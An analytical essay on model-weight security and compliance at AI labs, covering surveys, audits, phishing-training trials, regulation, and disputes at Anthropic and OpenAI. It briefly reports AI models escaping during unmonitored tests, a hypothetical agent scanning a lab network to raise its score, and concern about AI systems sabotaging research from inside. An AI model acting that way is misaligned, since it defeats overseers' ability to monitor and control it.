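One security analyst called attacks on models "futuristic" and was more worried about targeted phishing and malware. This may have been a realistic view of what attackers do. In Grosse and colleagues' later survey, 17.3% of respondents said they had seen somebody get around an AI system, but only five of the 139 described an attack on a model. Three of those five attacks were evasion, and the respondents doubted that two of the three were intentional.

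In September 2026 an engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, who posts online as Joe, described a similar divide. Joe wrote that security practitioners have experience with security incidents that safety researchers mostly lack, but do not understand models as well. Joe is well placed to see this divide because, according to an OpenAI job advertisement, the team designs policies and controls for AI agents and works closely with the group that builds the platforms those agents run on.

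These gaps in knowledge would matter most when a model does something that looks like an attack. Suppose an agent in a test environment starts scanning the lab's internal network. A safety researcher might suspect that the agent is trying to raise its score, and could guess what it will try next. An experienced incident responder would cancel the agent's passwords and keys, preserve the logs and check which other machines it had reached. Working alone, the researcher might destroy the evidence by restarting the test, and the responder might spend hours looking for a human intruder. A lab needs both kinds of knowledge, preferably before such an incident occurs.

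Still, this is one engineer's account of one company, written after an embarrassing incident, and a security engineer has an interest in showing that security experience matters. The account is also about safety researchers, who study how models behave and how to make them safe. It doesn't cover the much larger group of engineers who train models and run the clusters, and who may have plenty of experience with outages and other emergencies.

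Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, also treat cybersecurity and AI safety as separate communities and look for a middle ground between them. They write that the safety community largely saw the 2026 incidents as a crisis for alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. This supports Joe's view that the two groups approach the same event differently. But people who know each other's work can still interpret an event differently because they disagree about what matters.

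### Does ignorance cause workarounds?

The critics' case depends mainly on what security staff don't know. A security engineer who doesn't know where checkpoints go may write a rule that nobody can follow, and developers will then work around it. Most of the surveys, however, measured what developers don't know about attacks. Not knowing about attacks could lead a developer to break a rule by accident or think it pointless, but it would not make the rule harder to follow.

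The surveys also provide little evidence about evasion of security policies. Only one of the 21 people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed remembered a task that explicitly took attacks on models into account. Most of the others had not refused or avoided anything, because nobody had asked them to defend their models. Leaving out a defence that no policy requires is not a workaround, even if it leaves the model just as exposed.

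Grosse and colleagues report a statistically significant link between knowledge of attacks on machine learning and the number of protective measures an organisation had in place. Knowledge may have led to the measures, but people may also have learned about attacks by working on defences, or their employers may have paid for both. Having more measures was also linked to past exposure to attacks, a higher expected risk of attack and longer use of models in production. The link with time in production suggests that some organisations simply had more experience with machine learning.

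Knowing about adversarial machine learning was not enough to make Mink and colleagues' interviewees defend their models. Nearly half of the 21 had not heard of it, so at least 11 had, and at least ten of those had never put a defence in place. Their knowledge was often thin, and the three who had encountered the subject at university could describe a threat but not a concrete defence. But Mink and colleagues also found three problems that even a fully informed developer would face: nobody had clearly assigned responsibility for defending models, machine learning and security teams barely communicated, and companies put other goals first.

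Some developers may know about a defence and reject it because of its effect on the model. Mink and colleagues point out that defences with formal guarantees often make a model less accurate or more complex. Kakkad and colleagues report that 68% of their 12 respondents thought security practices could affect accuracy. The figure can't be exact, since no whole number out of 12 gives 68%, but it suggests that many saw a trade-off. Teaching developers more about attacks might change how they weigh that trade-off, but the defences would still have the same drawbacks.

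More knowledge could even make workarounds easier. An engineer who knows that an alarm goes off at 100 gigabytes can copy the weights in smaller pieces. Security staff who learn how training works might also find and close legitimate-looking routes they had missed, which would give developers more restrictions to work around.

The surveys probably understate what staff at a leading AI lab know about attacks, because the models are the lab's business and it may have a specialist team such as Joe's. Mink and colleagues' interviewees worked on tasks such as forecasting sales and estimating property values, and more than a fifth of Grosse and colleagues' respondents worked in organisations with fewer than 50 employees. Knowledge of adversarial machine learning is also a poor measure of whether someone can protect a model's weights. A thief can steal a login and copy the file without any special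 technique for attacking models, and security staff already have the ordinary skills needed to stop this.

A lab could test the critics' explanation more directly by using its own records to find the controls that developers often bypass, then asking each control's author what they knew about the affected work when they wrote the rule. If the author who set the alarm at 100 gigabytes had never heard of checkpoints, that would support the critics' explanation. If the author knew about checkpoints and chose that limit anyway, perhaps because a customer's contract required it, the workaround would have another cause. The lab could then explain the work to half of the uninformed authors, let them revise their rules, and compare workarounds under those rules with workarounds under the other half's rules. Deadlines and penalties would have to stay the same for both groups. If workarounds fell only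 under the revised rules, that would be good evidence that the authors' ignorance had been causing some of them.

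## How audits, training and metrics certify compliance that is only on paper

To run that comparison, a lab would have to know which controls its developers bypass. But security programmes tend to count completed procedures, which are easier to track than evasions and easier to show to an auditor.

### How paperwork becomes the measure

Testing whether an intruder could get hold of engineers' passwords and keys would take a skilled team several weeks, and the result might embarrass whoever paid for it. Counting the engineers who have taken the password course takes a few seconds. The count is a reasonable measure at first, since people who know how to protect a password may do it better. But once the security team has to report a completion rate to the board every quarter, it will try to raise that rate, for instance by sending reminders and shortening the course. Attestations, which are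 signed statements that someone has followed a rule, have the same weakness, because an engineer can sign one without reading it in a minute but has to explain a refusal.

Tickets are easy to close without fixing anything. A scanner that finds a server missing an update may open a ticket with a 30-day deadline. The engineer can install the update, mark the finding as a false alarm, or close the ticket and let the next scan open a new one with a new deadline. All three raise the share of tickets closed on time.

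Exceptions to a security policy can hide a problem for years. Say a lab gives a team a 90-day exception to move its data off an old server that keeps no access logs. The move is delayed, and a manager renews the exception seven times. After two years the server is no safer, but an auditor will find a valid approval. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the company's stricter safeguards for its more capable models, lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the next steps. So at least one leading lab had enough exceptions and bypasses to make reducing them a goal, though it didn't publish a number.

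Anthropic has also described a procedural target that got in the way of the work it was meant to ensure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, originally called for tests of models' dangerous abilities every three months. The company found that this "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing", and extended the interval to six months. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) listed several lapses, all of which it thought posed minimal risk. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The late finish is easier to catch in a compliance check, but the missing techniques matter more for judging whether the tests worked. These were safety tests rather than security controls, but a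 security team with a quarterly target faces the same temptation to put frequency ahead of thoroughness.

### What an audit establishes

Companies that sell software to other companies usually need a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate or both. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and an independent certification body decides whether a company meets it.

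| Document | What the assessor examines | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 1 | Whether the company's controls are suitably designed, on one date | Whether anyone uses them |
| SOC 2, Type 2 | The design, and whether the controls worked as described over a period, often 3 to 12 months | Systems outside the description, and attacks that the controls don't address |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the company has a working process for finding and managing its security risks | How well a particular control would stop a capable attacker |

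In all three cases, the company largely decides what the assessor looks at. For SOC 2, its managers write the system description and choose the controls meant to meet the criteria. For ISO 27001, the company defines the scope, assesses its own risks, and states which of the standard's reference controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest. Neither standard has a rule specific to model weights, so an auditor may examine them closely or not at all.

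Besides collecting signatures, auditors may watch a control in operation or repeat it themselves. A SOC 2 report lists the failures they found, although a customer who sees only a badge on a website won't see them. But checking that 25 access requests had the required approval doesn't test whether someone could get the model weights without approval.

By May 2025, Anthropic had a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate and two other certifications. Its scaling policy at the time also committed the company to a roughly annual review by an outside party, which would "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Most compliance reviews have the same focus, though companies rarely say so this plainly.

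### A 98 percent pass rate

A lab can report an accurate figure and still mislead its own board. Suppose a lab has 500 systems in its register and 490 of them pass its security checks, so its dashboard shows 98%. Someone then searches the network and finds 100 more systems that aren't in the register. Now 490 of 600 systems are known to pass, or about 82%.

The true figure is between 82%, if all 100 unregistered systems would fail, and just over 98%, if they would all pass. The lower end is more likely, because nobody has been reminding these systems' owners to update them. The lab can also raise the dashboard figure to 100% without fixing anything, by deleting the ten failing systems from the register and leaving them running.

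An audit based on the register would probably not help. An auditor who picks 25 of the 500 registered systems at random has only about a 40% chance of picking any of the ten failures, and no chance of picking an unregistered system. A compliance percentage also counts every system equally. If one of the 100 unregistered systems is the scratch server to which a researcher copied the model weights, it matters more than most of the other 599.

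Anthropic disclosed a real gap of this kind in August 2026, though it was in the company's safeguards against misuse, not its protection of weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to those platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging, so nobody could have found the gap by reviewing the logs.

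Anthropic then had a model search all the contractors' messages. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, nearly all of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the company's published risk report of February 2026 "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so its writers could have checked every system on their list and still missed these platforms. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low, and concluded that it probably had other gaps it didn't know about.

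### What security training changes

Training is one of the few formal measures whose effect on behaviour researchers have tested in a large experiment. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Over eight months in 2023, its security team sent each employee one fake phishing email a month. The emails used ten lures, including a shared document and a change to the vacation policy. Anyone who clicked the link failed.

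The organisation assigned employees at random to five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page, while those in the other four groups saw training material, either static or interactive, and either generic or adapted to the email they had fallen for. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email made a much bigger difference. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy, with almost the same rate among trained and untrained employees.

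A 1.7-point drop in click rates might matter little to a lab. If 20 people have access to its model weights and each has a 10% chance of clicking on a given email, an attacker who writes to all 20 has an 88% chance of at least one click. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3%, the attacker's chance falls to 82%. Requiring hardware keys at login would probably do more, since a stolen password would no longer be enough.

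Employees also had to take an online security course every year, and on average 83.7% were up to date when an email arrived. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently someone had finished the course and whether they clicked. People who had taken it in the past month did about as well as people who were overdue. A higher completion rate would therefore have been poor evidence of fewer clicks. The result can't show that the course was useless, because this comparison was not randomised and had no group that had never taken the course.

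The training did so little partly because few people received much of it. Only those who clicked saw the material, over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of the people who saw it formally completed it. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether such training helps at all. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain and colleagues, 2021) followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training after a failed test did no good and may have done harm. In a smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for the next failure. Ho and colleagues write that this suggests the benefit came mainly from the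 reminder.

By contrast, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) credits interactive training with a 52% fall in susceptibility to phishing over six to eight months. But the paper measured a change over time and acknowledges that its methods did not rule out every other explanation. If the lures varied as much as those in San Diego, a change in the mix of emails could alone produce a bigger fall. Ho and colleagues also cite a survey of 7,089 Korean organisations in which more time spent on training was associated with fewer security incidents, but organisations that invest more in training may also invest more in other security measures.

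The San Diego trial, the best of these studies, shows that a training course can meet a requirement for years without anyone knowing whether it works. The hospital system found out whether its course worked only because it left one group untrained. The trial tested only training, in a single hospital system, and counted clicks rather than break-ins, so it does not show that access reviews or code reviews fail as well.

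### The Delve allegations

The paperwork discussed so far was accurate but uninformative. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that in 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, an American startup that automated compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and steering customers to audit firms that approved reports without real checks. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports further allegations that the audit reports were identical and that some of the certifying firms were overseas and unaccredited. Delve, which had been valued at $300 million, publicly disputed the claims and attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Several customers still announced that they were moving to competitors.

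Delve's explanation for the similar wording is plausible. Two startups that use the same cloud provider and login service may well have nearly the same controls, and an honest auditor could describe them in nearly the same words. Similar wording is therefore weak evidence of fabrication, and invented test results would be much stronger. But if honest reports on different companies can be almost identical, a customer learns little about a particular company by reading its report.

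If the allegations are true, some of Delve's customers were victims of compliance theatre, because they believed they had bought a real audit. IANS warns that they may still be liable for relying on flawed certificates. Clarence Chio argues in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) that the affair exposes a gap between what a SOC 2 report describes and what happens inside a company. Chio has an interest in the matter, because he runs a company that sells software for assessing suppliers. One disputed case can't show how common that gap is. The allegations also don't concern the leading AI labs, whose customers and investors can ask harder questions than a startup's.

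### Security documents that governments ask for

Governments have begun to ask AI developers for security documents. Developers can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, those who sign must provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for their models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life.

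Whether a developer's security measures are adequate depends on a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers they are meant to stop. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists some of the measures, including protection of unreleased model parameters (the weights) and protection against insiders. A template for complying with the code, published by the evaluation organisation METR (2025), calls more specifically for encrypted weights and limits on unmonitored access by staff. It also exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

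The Commission has been able to check compliance since 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), its powers include requesting information, getting access to models and ordering recalls. But an official who requests information will mostly receive documents, and a developer with a modest goal and tidy records may look better than one with an ambitious goal and a candid list of failures. Access to a model lets an official test what the model does, but not whether an employee could steal a copy.

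California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, relies more on publication. Large developers must write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and update it at least once a year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification "by internal or external parties", and its internal arrangements for making sure that it follows the framework.

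California's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, and the law protects whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers may redact parts of the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Redaction is reasonable because a detailed public account of a lab's defences would help thieves, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence for judging compliance. Whistleblowers are therefore probably the most likely source of evidence that a lab isn't doing what it published.

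A lab might not have to report even a successful theft of its model weights. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025) quotes the California law's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, only if it "results in death, bodily injury". If a spy copied a lab's best model and kept it for later use, nobody would be hurt at first, so that part of the definition would not apply.

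Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) favors New York's RAISE Act, which required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections in the version the state's legislature passed. An advocacy group has reason to want the stricter law, but the difference matters because the weakest plan is the easiest to comply with when a company only has to publish a plan and follow it. If the law requires reasonable protections, a regulator can object to the plan itself, although it then needs people who can tell good security from bad.

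### Which insiders does a standard cover?

A dispute at Anthropic in May 2025 shows how much can depend on one definition in such a plan. Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.) On 14 May, about a week before announcing that it had put the standard into effect for a new model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers the standard covers. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders".

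The revised policy defines a "sophisticated insider" as anyone, regardless of skill, who has continuous access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard excludes these insiders but still covers basic insiders, who neither have such access nor can request it.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. The standard addressed two dangers. The first was that a model might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That danger depends on large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which Anthropic thought was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its restrictions) than from theft. The few employees able to steal the weights would hardly change the risk. The second danger was a model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic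 worried mainly that such AI systems would sabotage its work from inside, which does not require anyone to steal weights.

Critics replied that outsiders didn't know how many employees could request access, and that it might be most of the technical staff. The standard still covered criminal hackers, but critics doubted that Anthropic could keep them out if it wasn't protected against the employees whose accounts they would try to take over. They also thought theft mattered more than Anthropic said, since a less careful company or government could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. Some suspected that Anthropic had weakened the standard because it was about to miss it, though no public evidence settles whether it was.

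Anthropic's argument seems stronger for weapons than for research. A single stolen copy doesn't give thousands of amateurs access, at least until it spreads, but a well-funded rival could do a lot of research with one. The company had a better answer on hijacked accounts than its critics suggested. Its report describes a system in which an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. Neither a hacker with one stolen account nor a lone dishonest employee should get past that, so the new definition may have weakened Anthropic's promise more than its actual security. The company called the change a "minor revision" and said in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

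The argument resumed later in 2025, when *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on an online forum, argued that weights are only as safe as the cloud companies that host them. The policy promised protection from corporate espionage teams, but the post argued that the weights were probably not protected from such teams at the cloud companies themselves. An Anthropic employee replied that the May revision had put this kind of attack out of scope, which the critic disputed. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommended that the whole industry protect its most capable models even from malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, but it stated that the company could not commit to such recommendations on its own.

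None of this was compliance theatre in the strict sense, because Anthropic published the old wording, the new wording and its reasons. Critics could examine the change only because of that record. But a reader who knew only that Anthropic had met its ASL-3 standard could easily have thought the company was protected against its own engineers. Regulators checking a promise to guard against "insiders" will have to ask which people the word covers.

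### What formal compliance is good for

The best argument for formal compliance is that it gets things done that good intentions alone would not. Anthropic's standard anticipated that 5 to 10% of employees would work on security, and in May 2025 the company reported 5.2%, counting "security-adjacent" roles. The figure invites suspicion because it is so close to the bottom of that range and "security-adjacent" is a loose category. Still, a head of security who wants to hire is in a much better position if they can point to a published commitment than if they can only say that the team is busy.

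A formal requirement can also teach a company about its own systems. Anthropic found that limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights forced it to work out how data was flowing out, and this knowledge then helped it detect and respond to attacks. It also said that outside audits of its first ASL-3 design led to important suggestions for improvement. In its 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company concluded that the policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards. Companies rarely report that their own main policies failed, so this conclusion deserves some discount, but the specific examples are believable.

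Records are useful even when they turn out to be wrong. Anthropic could correct its February risk assessment because it had written one, and the correction helped outsiders judge how far to trust the next. If a lab had no policy, register or exception list, nobody could show that its practice differed from its promises. Dropping the paperwork to avoid paper compliance would not protect any more servers, and it would make the unprotected ones harder to find.

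### Measures that are harder to fake

Labs can keep the paperwork and add measures that depend less on it. The most direct is an adversarial test, in which skilled people try to do what the controls are supposed to prevent. A lab could store a worthless file that looks like model weights, ask a team to smuggle it out, and record how far the team got and when anyone noticed. Anthropic's 2024 plans included decoys such as fake model weights to catch real intruders.

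A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a lab is secure. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A lab can also make the test easy by warning the defenders, hiring a weak team or declaring the researchers' scratch servers off limits, so readers need to know the rules of the test to interpret the result.

The register is simpler to check. The lab can search its network, cloud accounts and bills for systems missing from the register, and report that number alongside the pass rate. In the invented example, the board would then see "490 of at least 600" instead of 98%. People whose score depends on the result should not do the search.

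The age of open exceptions is more informative than their number. Age should be counted from the first approval, because otherwise the seven renewals of the unlogged server's exception would make a two-year-old problem look less than 90 days old. A useful report would list the oldest exceptions that affect model weights and name the person who keeps renewing each one. A team could still close an old exception and open a new one for the same server under another name, so somebody also has to compare the servers that old and new exceptions cover.

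Compliance programmes seem least likely to measure the time lost to each control. The logs often already show the delay between a request and its approval, and the lab can ask a sample of researchers how much time the interruption actually took. A control that takes 12 minutes and is used 240 times a day deserves attention before one that takes an hour and is used once a month. If the lab rewards only speed, though, approvers will click "yes" without reading. To guard against that, it can add test requests that should be refused, such as one from an engineer who has left the project, and count how many are approved.

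Dameff and Mirian (2025), two researchers on the San Diego trial, recommend in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* treating security research like medical research and always measuring outcomes. In a lab, a randomised trial of a new control would work best if it measured frequent events, such as clicks on fake emails, forgotten copies of weights and wrongly approved requests. Thefts of model weights are, as far as anyone knows, too rare for a single lab to use as an outcome.

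## Deadlines, incentives and the power to say no

Better measurements help a lab only if somebody with the power to delay its work acts on them. Some former employees and security researchers think lab leaders knew that security was weak and chose speed anyway. If so, closer contact between security staff and model developers would have changed little, because the security staff would have learned how training works and written better rules but still lost the argument about the release date.

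### Why a well-informed lab may choose speed

Suppose a control would delay a new model by four weeks and lower the chance of a theft by five percentage points (all the figures here are invented). Each week of delay costs the lab $50 million, so the control costs $200 million. A theft would cost the lab $1 billion and would cost other people, such as the victims of attacks made with the stolen model, another $9 billion. The control therefore reduces expected losses from theft by $50 million for the lab and by $500 million in total. A chief executive who knows all this but looks only at the lab's accounts will reject the control.

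Executives know the cost of delay much better than the benefit of security. A sales team can estimate that cost, but nobody can say with confidence how much a security control lowers the chance of theft, and the lab may never notice a theft that does happen. An executive who skips the control will usually face no consequences and will get an earlier release.

Competition makes the choice harder. Suppose $20 million of the $200 million is revenue that arrives later, and the other $180 million comes from customers who go to a rival. If both labs adopt the control, neither takes the other's customers, so each loses $20 million and saves $50 million. The table shows one lab's gain or loss relative to neither lab adopting the control.

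| | The rival adopts the control | The rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **The lab adopts the control** | +$30 million | −$150 million |
| **The lab skips it** | +$180 million | 0 |

The lab earns more by skipping the control, whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore skip it, and each ends up $30 million worse off than if both had adopted it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which a law binding both labs could solve but better relations between one lab's teams could not.

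Labs themselves use the argument about rivals. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

But contact between teams can change how much a control costs. If researchers helped redesign the control in the example so that it took three days instead of four weeks, it would cost the lab about $21 million and be worth adopting even alone. Leaders may choose speed partly because nobody has offered them a fast way to be secure, in which case both explanations are partly right.

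### What OpenAI's leaders heard

Most of the public evidence about leaders' choices concerns OpenAI. A Reuters report, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026), draws on five people familiar with the matter. They said that employees began raising concerns with top leaders and the board before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology with relative ease. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

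One complaint was that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), three of the sources said that researchers' changes to internal testing tools did not always go through regular security reviews. OpenAI says it now carries out such reviews periodically.

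Researchers at the security startup Hacktron have since gained access to the repository, according to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026). They started from a bug in OpenAI's public forum, took over employees' ChatGPT accounts, and got into the repository in less than 72 hours. They stopped before reading the source code.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, blamed competition in a post that Reuters quotes. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" and that moving fast matters more to them than being secure, even against America's greatest adversaries. This is his interpretation of other people's motives, though he had worked inside the company.

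OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company is among the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". OpenAI also said that the shared repository holds neither the model weights nor all of its code, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. If so, the employees' complaint applies more to research ideas than to weights. Reuters' sources also described a recent change of strategy that included reassigning a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure.

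The New York Times had more direct evidence, because its reporters saw some of the messages. Its article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols. According to an AI-generated summary attached to The Straits Times' copy of the article (2026), OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues.

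These emails are strong evidence against the idea that the two sides never talked, because the warning reached people with authority and they answered it with a deadline. It is less clear what they had understood. Executives may have believed that the tests were safe enough, which would have been easier to believe after an email expressing general worry than after one that named the unmonitored tests and what monitoring them would require. Reporters also look for warnings that came true. OpenAI's executives presumably received others that proved groundless, and without knowing how many, nobody can judge how unreasonable it was to continue.

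### Aschenbrenner and Gladstone AI

An older dispute at OpenAI was about how the company treated a researcher who kept raising security concerns. In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights or research secrets. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that colleagues and some leaders had called the memo helpful. After a security incident, he also sent it to some board members, which he said angered management and led to a formal warning.

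OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says the leak was a planning document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He also says the company told him that the memo was a major reason he was fired rather than warned again. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. It disputed his description of its security and said that, before he joined, it had dealt with an early 2023 breach and told the board about it.

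The two accounts cannot both be right about the motive, and no public document settles it. In October 2026, Abdullahi reported that OpenAI had dismissed three more researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information (*OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, 2026). A lab that takes theft seriously has to punish leaks. But colleagues who can't see the evidence may conclude that it is risky to complain about security, particularly to anyone outside their chain of command.

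Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American government agencies, met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others as part of an investigation coordinated with the State Department. It told The Washington Times (2024) that its founders had heard of staff taking their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work, and of people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. Edouard Harris, its technology chief, said people in the industry often argued that they could not take time for security because "the Chinese will catch up".

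Harris called that an illusion because he thought thieves were already routinely stealing American work, leaving no lead to protect. If he was right, the $1 billion in the invented example is too low, because after a theft the lab would also lose the lead it had skipped the control to keep. A lab that believed this would buy more security for purely competitive reasons.

Gladstone's interviews also turned up ignorance about the threat. According to one insider, a security official told an AI worker that their lab had no concern about Chinese theft because no model of similar quality had appeared in China. But a spy has no reason to publish a stolen model, and a security official who thinks otherwise won't ask for stronger controls, even if management would pay for them. The story reached the newspaper third-hand, though, and Gladstone did not say which lab it came from. Google DeepMind replied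 that safety had always been a core part of its work, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

### Who could have slowed research sooner?

In its statement of 21 July 2026 on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity" while it patched vulnerabilities. Over the next few weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused one stage of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and put its largest planned run on hold. The company said that meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

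OpenAI could slow itself down when it wanted to, without a new law or a promise from its rivals. It also had some of the monitoring it needed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company was already monitoring many of its major training runs, but not the tests in question. Extending that monitoring to the tests would have taken money, computing power and time, but researchers and security staff would not have had to invent it first.

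OpenAI has not said who gave the order in July, but it said it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on the controls and their impact. This suggests that management imposed the controls and the committee supervised. If so, management could probably have ordered at least the extra monitoring when the two employees wrote. A security team with the authority to order it alone would not have needed to ask.

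In the executives' defence, they knew much more in July than in the spring. In the spring they were weighing a guaranteed delay against a kind of accident that had never happened, and the models eventually escaped through a flaw nobody had known about. They may have understood the danger and ignored it, or they may not have believed in it until it happened. Public embarrassment would have pushed them to act in either case.

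The pause does show that competitive pressure has limits. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign and argued that labs should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios also quoted a prediction that market pressure would help determine how long such efforts last.

### Reporting lines, vetoes and boards

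If the trouble lies in who decides, the simplest remedy is to change whom the head of security reports to. Every manager between that person and the chief executive can settle a dispute in favour of a release before the chief executive hears of it. OpenAI has moved away from having security report directly to the chief executive. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model* that Sam Altman gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams in March 2026 to concentrate on raising capital and building data centres.

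In July OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president for both research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, while critics replied that a team inside research has less power to delay or block a product. Aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* reports that Chen's memo also said release cycles "have come down greatly". Chen was therefore responsible for both a faster schedule and the people who might object to it.

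That change concerned safety teams, but the same trade-off applies to security. A security chief inside research will hear about a new training run early, when changes are easier to make, but will have trouble stopping it if their boss wants it finished. Independence doesn't guarantee that leaders will listen, either. According to Reuters, the employees' warnings reached the board, so the board would have learned nothing new through a shorter reporting line.

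A veto goes further, because the security team no longer has to persuade anyone, but OpenAI's early experience with safety reviews shows how it can fail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 about a board that reviewed new models before release. He said he had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after learning of the tests (excerpted in NZ Herald). Microsoft denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It later reversed that position, according to a letter to Altman from two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan.

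A fixed launch date can weaken a veto without anyone overruling it. In 2024, members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush tests of a model called GPT-4 Omni to meet a May launch date, three people told The Washington Post, in a report carried by the Sun Journal. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* quotes OpenAI as saying it "didn't cut corners". A member of the team that ran the tests said there had been enough time, though the work had been squeezed. The testers could in principle have reported a serious problem, but doing so would have disrupted a launch the company was already preparing to celebrate.

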